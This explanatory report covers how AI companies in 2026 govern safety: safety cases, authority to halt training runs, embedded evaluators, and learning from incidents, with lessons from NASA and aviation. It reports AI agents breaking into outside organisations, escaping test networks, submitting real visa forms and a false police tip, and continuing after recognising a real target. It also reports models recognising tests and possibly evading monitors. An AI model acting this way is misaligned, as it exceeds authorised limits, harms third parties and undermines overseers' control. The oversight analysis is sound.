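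METR (2026) reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reported that the model often reasoned about the test environment. METR was concerned that further training might teach models to evade monitoring. It concluded that ordinary tests before release could not rule this out, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

A company can respond by relying more on evidence that doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour. For example, an engineer can check whether a network has a route to the internet, whatever the model intends. The evidence is weaker when the company uses the model to attack the network, because a model that held back would make the barriers look stronger than they are. OpenAI's guidelines call for limits on test recognition, and exceeding them would block a run. They also say the automated graders that reward a model should not see its written reasoning,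 because a model punished for what it writes may learn to leave out its bad intentions.

Records of ordinary work are another source of evidence, because a model is less likely to identify a routine task as a test. But the company can collect them only after it has given the model real access, and their quality depends on the monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

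### When a company cannot prove it

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, thinks AI companies are unlikely to make safety cases that justify high confidence. In Mylius's summary of his view, the companies would struggle to make their systems secure enough and to deal with models that scheme against them. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt also thinks that writing such cases harms a company's judgement, and he would prefer staff to focus on collecting evidence.

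Mylius replies that a systematic search for hazards improves a company's decisions even if the finished case is weak. Feakins and colleagues add that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk. Both replies are reasonable, but they defend safety cases as a way of thinking, which a company could adopt without being required to prove safety. If Greenblatt is right, a strict requirement would stop frontier training until safety research improved. A lenient one would let companies proceed with weak cases, and its main benefit would be to make them state which claims they could not support.

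Competition makes it expensive for one company to apply the strict version alone. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that the whole industry share the burden. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) describes Jakub Pachocki's plan for common limits on AI capability, which no developer would cross until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Altman and Brockman then proposed on 30 November that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

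Pachocki did not say where the plan's first limit should be. He would base it partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. The offshore duty had force because an operator could not run its platform if the regulator refused to accept its safety case. An AI company that judges its own safety case can lower the standard of proof when its argument is weak.

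## Who should be able to stop a training run or a release?

A safety case protects people only if someone has the power to reject it. If that person is also responsible for delivering the model on time, they have to weigh every doubt about safety against the deadline. After NASA lost a second space shuttle, the investigators proposed giving the two jobs to different people.

### The authority NASA lacked

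On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing and made a hole, which let in hot gas on the return. Engineers saw the impact on film and asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but never got them. Managers thought of foam as a maintenance problem and expected the engineers to prove the wing was unsafe, which was hard to do without pictures.

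The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that the shuttle programme's managers controlled its schedule, its budget and exceptions to its technical rules. They were trying to finish a stage of the space station by 19 February 2004, and some had a screensaver that counted down to that date. The safety staff who might have objected depended on the programme for much of their funding.

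The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and have the sole right to grant exceptions. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The navy's SUBSAFE programme, which the board had studied, already divided the work similarly.

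NASA adopted a version of this, and in June 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety declined to approve the next shuttle launch because more foam might come off. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. He argued that the foam endangered the shuttle more than the crew, who could shelter on the space station. The flight went well, but we can't tell from that who was right. The two officials could formally object but couldn't veto the launch, though Griffin had to overrule them openly and give his reasons.

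### Three lines and a board

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management by the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line is the teams that build and run the product, who are responsible for its risks. The second line is a risk function, often under a chief risk officer, that sets the methods, advises the teams and challenges their judgements. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors instead of to management. A risk committee of directors who do not run the business reads the reports and can demand changes.

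Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed in 2023 that AI companies adopt this model. The first line would be the research and product teams, and the second would include the staff who assess dangerous capabilities. In a separate paper, Schuett argued that frontier developers need an internal audit function. Campos and colleagues' risk framework has much the same structure, with a senior executive for risk and a board committee.

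Internal auditors could have helped OpenAI before July 2026 even if they knew little about AI agents. They would only have needed to ask whether a report of agents going online in May had reached the staff who judged the alert in June.

The record in banking is discouraging, though. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security" before the financial crisis. The banks had blurred the lines' responsibilities, and risk staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in revenue. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, while rising interest rates were reducing the value of its bonds.

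Directors and auditors also work too slowly to stop an accident that takes an hour, so front-line staff need stop authority, the recognised power to halt work on safety grounds. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, US regulators told offshore operators to give everyone on site the right to stop work when danger is imminent, without fear of reprisal. Work can then resume only after one designated person decides that the danger has passed.

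### Who decides at the AI companies

At OpenAI, a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership then makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, it accepted conditions from the attorney general of Delaware that let the committee halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The conditions mention releases but not training runs, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

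OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar gap because it names nobody who can halt a training run. In it, OpenAI commits not to release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for oversight under European law. The guidelines of September 2026 fill the gap on paper by letting senior research and safety leaders each veto a run.

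The state of OpenAI's second line is in dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July, the month of the break-in, the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this promise for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

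That is a serious argument about competition, but it makes the decision to stop depend on what rivals are doing as well as on the danger. The earlier policy also let the board approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, so the people meant to enforce the limit could also remove it. This is why NASA's investigators had wanted someone outside the programme to hold the right to grant exceptions.

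### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped work several times in 2026, which is better evidence than any policy. Each time the company itself made the decision, and neither appears to have said publicly which person or committee gave the order.

| What stopped | Trigger | Known cost | Did it resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in | Staff had to review each type of work separately | In stages, with much of the work on the Astra model still paused on 18 August |
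| OpenAI, August: reward-based training of the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | The break-in, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Two weeks of training, plus delays to other research | Yes, the largest run on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August: hacking tests by outside firms, and riskier training environments | Claude models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests | Several weeks for the training | The training pause was temporary; the status of the tests is unclear |
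| OpenAI, September: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A research model got limited internet access | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | A planned product | Not known |

The August decision shows how quickly a company can act on a test result. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. It halted the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. NASA's managers had twice made the mistake of waiting for proof of danger.

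OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" but gives no total, so outsiders cannot judge how much the company is willing to give up for safety. The shelved release may be the most expensive of these decisions. It is also the most like a veto, because OpenAI apparently acted on its own tests before the public had the model. But the Wall Street Journal reported the decision from inside sources, so the public knows little about how OpenAI made it.

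Restarts deserve as much attention as pauses. In August OpenAI resumed training after it had strengthened its research network and tested it for weaknesses by attacking it. On about 20 September, a model still got online through a configuration error, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI then had teams of agents attack the network again. Some of them escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training again.

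The network on which OpenAI had restarted training in August was still open in ways nobody there knew about. More capable agents may have found routes that earlier ones would have missed, but that is also a reason to demand stronger evidence before each restart. In October, OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors, which does not rule out other routes.

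### Thirty minutes to prove a false alarm

On 27 June, OpenAI staff let the test continue after an alert. OpenAI has since changed the rule for the people on call. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The new rule makes sense because a needless pause costs far less than a missed attack. If a six-hour pause wastes $500,000 of computing time and an unstopped attack would cost $100 million, pausing is cheaper on average whenever the chance that the alert is genuine is above one in 200. These figures are invented, but waiting for proof of danger would make sense only if the damage were far smaller or a pause far more expensive.

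OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting the activity, so an agent could keep going for about an hour. That would still be much faster than the response on 19 July. The monitoring covers training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by Astra.

It is less clear how firm the rule is. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as immediate and required, but OpenAI writes only that responders are "expected to" pause. The researchers whose run would stop help judge the alert, and OpenAI does not explain what happens if they disagree with the security team. In its August post on the break-in, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but it did not name those people. It eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases. This would remove the temptation to wait, provided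 that agents cannot interfere with the monitors.

A company could check whether responders dismiss alerts too readily by counting the alerts they cleared in the last few minutes before the deadline and having someone outside the team re-examine them.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to what employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks.

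The case for such access is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover all internal use. Apollo is one of the evaluators, so it has an interest in the argument, but the events of July support it.

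Anthropic's terms are more generous. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will see almost everything Anthropic's own risk team sees, apart from user data, legal matters and the design of the models. Anthropic can ask them to redact information in a few categories fixed in advance, but cannot forbid publication.

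This differs from METR's earlier work at OpenAI. METR disclosed that its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested an open model, OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft. METR says its conclusions did not change, and OpenAI did publish which of METR's recommendations it had followed.

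OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four organisations are narrower. As Mowshowitz describes them, the evaluators cannot access the company's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, including internal incidents, but will begin with a single large training run. Transluce has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the four has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

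Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account. Even if the company is right, other employees may well become more cautious.

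In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He points out that METR admits to strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also notes that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away.

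The most important difference is that a bank examiner acts for a regulator that can issue orders, while an embedded evaluator can only report, and only for as long as the company allows it to stay. Evaluators' social ties to AI companies are harder to avoid than commercial ones, because few people can judge a frontier model without having worked near one. Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued against this kind of relationship in an open letter.

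### What governments can compel

| Check | What it can compel | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing | Power to stop a run, or to stay if the company ends the arrangement |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, and compliance with it | An outside audit, a limit on risk, or a power to block a release |
| EU rules on general-purpose AI | Documents, access for evaluation, and restriction or withdrawal of a model from the European market | Much control over models that a company uses only internally |
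| White House accord | Nothing | Penalties, a supervising agency and named auditors |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they govern safety internally. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. They must also protect safety employees who report a catastrophic danger, and give them an anonymous channel whose reports reach the directors. The law does not give these employees the power to stop a training run or a release. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI could go further, since California has asked the court for an order as well as money.

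Other states are following California. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that his company supports California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and that other states should converge on these laws. He also endorses two bills that California's legislature had passed by September. SB 813 would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set rules on the independence of AI auditors. As he describes them, neither bill would let an auditor stop a release. He calls for national rules that would determine when development should slow or stop. He promises that, until those rules exist, OpenAI will stop work it cannot make safe, which leaves OpenAI to judge whether its own work is safe.

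The European Union has the strongest formal power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most capable models, evaluate them, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, under which they assign risk oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance to different parts of the organisation, much like the three lines model. But the power applies to models on the European market, and an accident during training could happen months before a model gets there.

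The White House accord of 29 September has a similar structure and no legal force. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* lists the accord's four layers as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to aim for the board committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The dates make it possible to see which companies are late, but the accord does not oblige a company to stop if its auditor finds that the controls do not work.

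The federal government may still do more. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around the beginning of February. In August, members of Congress were also working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026).

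### Do outsiders know enough?

Companies can object that no outsider understands their models well enough to overrule their decisions, and Barkett and colleagues expect this gap in understanding to widen. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

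The objection is partly about access, which the companies control. When METR and Redwood Research got the records of the Hugging Face attack, they explained the agents' motives better than OpenAI's own technical report did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance that depend largely on how much auditors can see. The lowest is the best of current practice. The paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the organisation as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

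Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo. But the paper proposes rules that would constrain those organisations, such as waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a public body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It also proposes that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which might happen within weeks at an AI company.

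Staff on call have to decide whether an alert in the middle of the night is genuine, because outsiders are in a weaker position to judge and a regulator would be too slow. But an outsider needs little knowledge of AI to check whether those staff can stop a run. An auditor could arrive unannounced at three in the morning, ask for a drill on a harmless run, and time how long the engineer takes to halt it without calling a manager. The auditor could then check the records of the last ten real halts to see who lifted them and on what evidence.

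## How do AI companies learn from incidents and near misses?

Halting a dangerous run limits the damage from that run. To prevent the next accident, people also have to find out why this one happened and tell other companies. Aviation has done this systematically for half a century. AI companies had little practice at it when their agents began breaking into other organisations' computers in 2026.

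### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts accounts from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. People who file reports give their names so that analysts can phone them with questions. NASA then removes anything that could identify the person, sends out alerts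 about urgent hazards and publishes many of the reports in a database.

People file reports with NASA partly out of self-interest. The FAA promises not to use the reports as evidence against them. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, such as straying into the wrong airspace, if the person reported it within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

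NASA receives about 100,000 aviation safety reports a year. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, counted 1,201 accidents in 2024, according to Daleo's *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*. Analysts therefore have roughly 80 reports for every accident, though many of the reports describe minor problems.

Even plentiful data on near misses do not help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that airliners and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other there more than 15,000 times in roughly the previous three years. A review for Congress concluded in November 2026 that the FAA and the army had done too little about the danger, and that some of the weaknesses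 persist (UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington*).

### Where just culture draws the line

Under a just culture, an organisation does not punish people for honest mistakes that are reasonable given their training and experience, but it holds them responsible for gross negligence and deliberate violations. European aviation law uses much the same definition. The aim is to keep people willing to report without excusing everything they do.

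A widely used version, by the safety consultant David Marx, distinguishes three kinds of conduct. Suppose an engineer on call at an AI company lets a test continue after an alert, and an agent breaks into a real company:

| What the engineer did | Kind of conduct | Fair response |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the alert and thought the agent was attacking a practice target | Error | Support the engineer and make the alert clearer |
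| Dismissed the alert unread, because almost all the others that month had been false | At-risk behaviour | Coach the engineer and reduce the false alerts |
| Knew the target was real but wanted to finish the test before a deadline | Recklessness | Discipline the engineer |

The response does not depend on the damage. The third engineer deserves the same discipline even if the agent fails to get in, because the engineer's choice was equally bad.

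Managers can also ask whether another engineer with the same training would probably have done the same thing. If so, replacing this one will not fix the problem. But the managers who judge the engineer may also have set the deadline the engineer was working to. For this reason, Dekker argued that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it is drawn, so the decision should go to someone outside the engineer's chain of command.

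### How a good investigation works

Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, because the board may have to criticise the FAA, which belongs to that department. The NTSB can demand evidence but cannot fine anyone or change the rules. Manufacturers and airlines contribute their expertise to its investigations, but the board writes the conclusions and publishes them. A good investigation has five steps, which would suit an AI company as well:

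1. **Preserve the evidence.** Investigators secure the flight recorders. At an AI company, they would save the agents' logs, the exact version of the model and the network settings before anyone repairs them.
2. **Build the timeline.** They put the records in order and note what each person knew at each moment, leaving out what became clear only later.
3. **Look past the last person involved.** They ask why that person's action seemed sensible, and who designed the alert, approved the test and set the schedule.
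4. **Issue recommendations.** Each one goes to a named body that can carry it out, and is specific enough for someone to check.
5. **Check that they were carried out.** The FAA has to answer each NTSB recommendation within 90 days, and the board keeps it open until it is satisfied with the response.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted such methods to AI agents, sorting the causes of incidents into three categories. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent had in a particular case. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. This last category describes behaviour and doesn't assume that agents think like people.

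To find out which causes applied, investigators need three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs** with the prompts, outside information, written reasoning and actions of the agent, all with times. Logs should also cover the software around the model.
- **System documentation and access**, including a record of changes and, in serious cases, enough access to run the same version again.
- **Tool information**, such as what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it, and any errors.

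Ezell and colleagues would let companies remove private details from an incident report, provided they keep the full records for investigators. They note that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. Some incidents are discovered much later than 30 days. A model's written reasoning is also limited as evidence, because it does not always match how the model reached its decision.

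Their three AI categories leave out the organisation. The aviation scheme they cite has four levels, and the top two cover the organisation's influence and its supervision of the work. An investigator who used only the AI categories could describe the agent's mistake and the faulty network in detail without asking whose job it was to check the network.

### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in. By the next day it had found that Claude, its AI model, had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests, the first in April. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

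The tests took place on systems run by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because the two companies had misunderstood each other. Neither had properly checked the connections or watched the logs as the tests ran. In the most serious case, Claude obtained passwords and several hundred rows of a company's data. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

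The break-ins occurred in only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of them. Occasional spot checks are therefore a poor way to find such incidents, and Anthropic has promised continuous monitoring. It could look back as far as April only because it had kept the records.

Ezell and colleagues would class the open connection and the false instructions as contextual factors, and Claude's belief that real computers were part of the exercise as an error of understanding. That error does not fully explain the incidents, because in one case the model continued after recognising that its target was real. The newest of the three models stopped when it realised this, although Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Anthropic listed the checks that it and Irregular had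 missed but did not explain who should have carried them out.

Models from Meta and Google also reached outside organisations during tests. Both companies blamed misconfigured tests, and both cases involved the same contractor. A contractor that works for several developers can repeat one mistake at all of them, but it can also warn them faster than anyone else if its contracts let it tell one client what went wrong at another.

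In October Anthropic disclosed more cases, this time from tests on ordinary websites. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there in May and August. Another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but the website's filter marked the tip as spam.

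Anthropic described most of these cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026)). In July it had called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model's alignment. Each description may be right for its own cases. But OpenAI's agents also rarely gave up on tasks they could not do. "Misconfigured test" therefore looks like an incomplete explanation, because a fault in the network explains how an agent could reach a real target but not why it kept going.

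### How soon the victims heard

A victim can hear of an incident late because the company is slow to notice it, slow to report it, or both. Anthropic took up to about three months to notice the break-ins at the three organisations, but contacted the organisations within three days of identifying them. It noticed the false murder tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later, according to the dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay unacceptable. Most of it came from poor monitoring, which a stricter reporting deadline would not have fixed.

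Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, counts about 30 disclosed cases and criticises how long victims waited to be told. The Australian government did not learn of access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, until 84 days later. In Google's case the delay was about four months. Parnes co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest, but his complaint is reasonable. A government that does not know about an intrusion cannot check what the agent saw or changed, or close the weakness before someone else finds it.

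### Could an earlier warning have prevented later cases?

OpenAI's disclosure in July reached another company, which United's warning in 1974 failed to do. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began its review, but its three break-ins had already happened.

Each company had an earlier chance to alert the other. If Anthropic had noticed the first break-in in April and published it, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to investigate in late May, when its staff saw agents going online without permission. If OpenAI had shared that observation in May, Anthropic might have searched its records two months sooner. An earlier search could have prevented some of Anthropic's later break-ins, but the company gave no exact dates for them, so it is impossible to tell how many.

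Anthropic also drew too narrow a lesson in July. It searched its hacking tests for agents that had got online when they should not have, but it did not search its tests on ordinary websites, because the agents in those tests were meant to be online. As a result, the false murder tip went unnoticed until 28 September, and a model submitted more visa applications in August. Anthropic might have prevented the August applications if it had asked where any agent could act on a real website.

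Companies did most of their known sharing with each other through public posts. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement under which its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it is not publicly known whether anyone used it to warn others about these incidents. A public post reaches everyone, but it usually comes after lawyers and managers have approved the wording, while a short private warning could go out the same day.

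### What companies have to report

| Rules | What a company has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mainly incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm to people, property, rights or critical infrastructure, and serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code, depending on the harm |
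| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Serious safety incidents | 72 hours |
| US federal guidance | Incidents and near misses, voluntarily | None |

The Hugging Face break-in is an example of the first of these. Californian officials said it did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require companies to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

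The federal government became involved in October, after Anthropic's disclosures. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and one of its members began to design a process for this. Congress does not appear to have passed a law to enforce the demand. A week later, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices. The agencies write "super intelligence" where others write "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires it.

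Their most useful contribution may be their definition of a "control incident", which occurs when an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that break the limits its operator has set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable risk of one. Under these definitions, agents going online without permission in May would probably have counted as an incident by itself. In California, by contrast, a company can wait to report such an event until someone is hurt.

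The agencies also advise companies to preserve the model and its environment for investigators, and to test monitors and shutdown mechanisms before a restart (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). They also recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which costs little and is useful because a victim may notice strange activity before the company does.

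GovAI would make much of this compulsory. It wants the law to require companies to report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and to specify which records they must keep. Regulators would also check whether companies had made the repairs they promised. The main danger is that a regulator might receive too many reports and miss the important one, as the nuclear regulator did before Three Mile Island. If every odd action by an agent counted, there might be thousands. NASA copes with 100,000 reports a year because trained analysts sort them.

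### Protection for people who report

An employee may know about a danger that the company has not reported. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. Someone who only saw agents using an unauthorised message board might not meet that test. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader in one respect, because it also protects contractors and former employees. A US Senate bill from 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would ban retaliation nationwide but does not appear to have become law.

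These laws are designed for people who accuse their employer of something. Most ASRS reports are more modest and often describe the reporter's own mistake. Barkett and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, which they describe as anonymous and no-fault. ASRS itself is confidential rather than anonymous, because NASA knows who the reporters are until its analysts have finished with their reports.

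Confidentiality would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few dozen people may know about a particular training run, so colleagues could guess who had reported a problem with it. The organisation collecting the reports could publish only the hazard, or wait until several companies had reported something similar. Such protection is more important after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, whatever the reason, because employees who fear for their jobs will not rely on a promise from their own managers.

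### An accident investigator for AI

On 18 November a Republican and a Democrat in Congress introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the board would look for root causes and make recommendations. Like the NTSB, it would have no power to enforce them and would not assign legal liability.

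But the board would belong to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which co-wrote the October guidance, so it might have to decide whether its own agency's advice was at fault. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation because of this kind of conflict. The board's members could also be dismissed before they finish an investigation. The Department of Homeland Security, which CISA belongs to, created a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 and dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of telephone companies.

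Other proposals give investigators more power. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 would require developers to report serious incidents and give qualified outsiders the access they need to investigate them (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). The same month, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a body that would set standards for isolating AI models and publish a register of major incidents. The drawback of giving both tasks to one body is that it would sometimes have to investigate the failure of its own standards.

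Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), he thinks the recent incidents point mainly to engineering mistakes rather than an existential risk from AI. He may be right about the incidents, but that is a weak argument against having an investigator, because the NTSB spends much of its time on engineering mistakes and finding them has made flying safer.

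### The price of openness

A candid incident report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Ezell and colleagues add that unclear liability discourages companies from documenting incidents at all.

Suppose, with invented figures, that reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, while hiding it would cost $100 million if it came out. A company that cared only about money would report if it thought the chance of discovery was above 10 percent. That chance may often be lower, since the victims Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing. If legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $2 million, the company would report whenever the chance was above 2 percent. Better monitoring by possible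 victims would also encourage reporting, by making discovery more likely.

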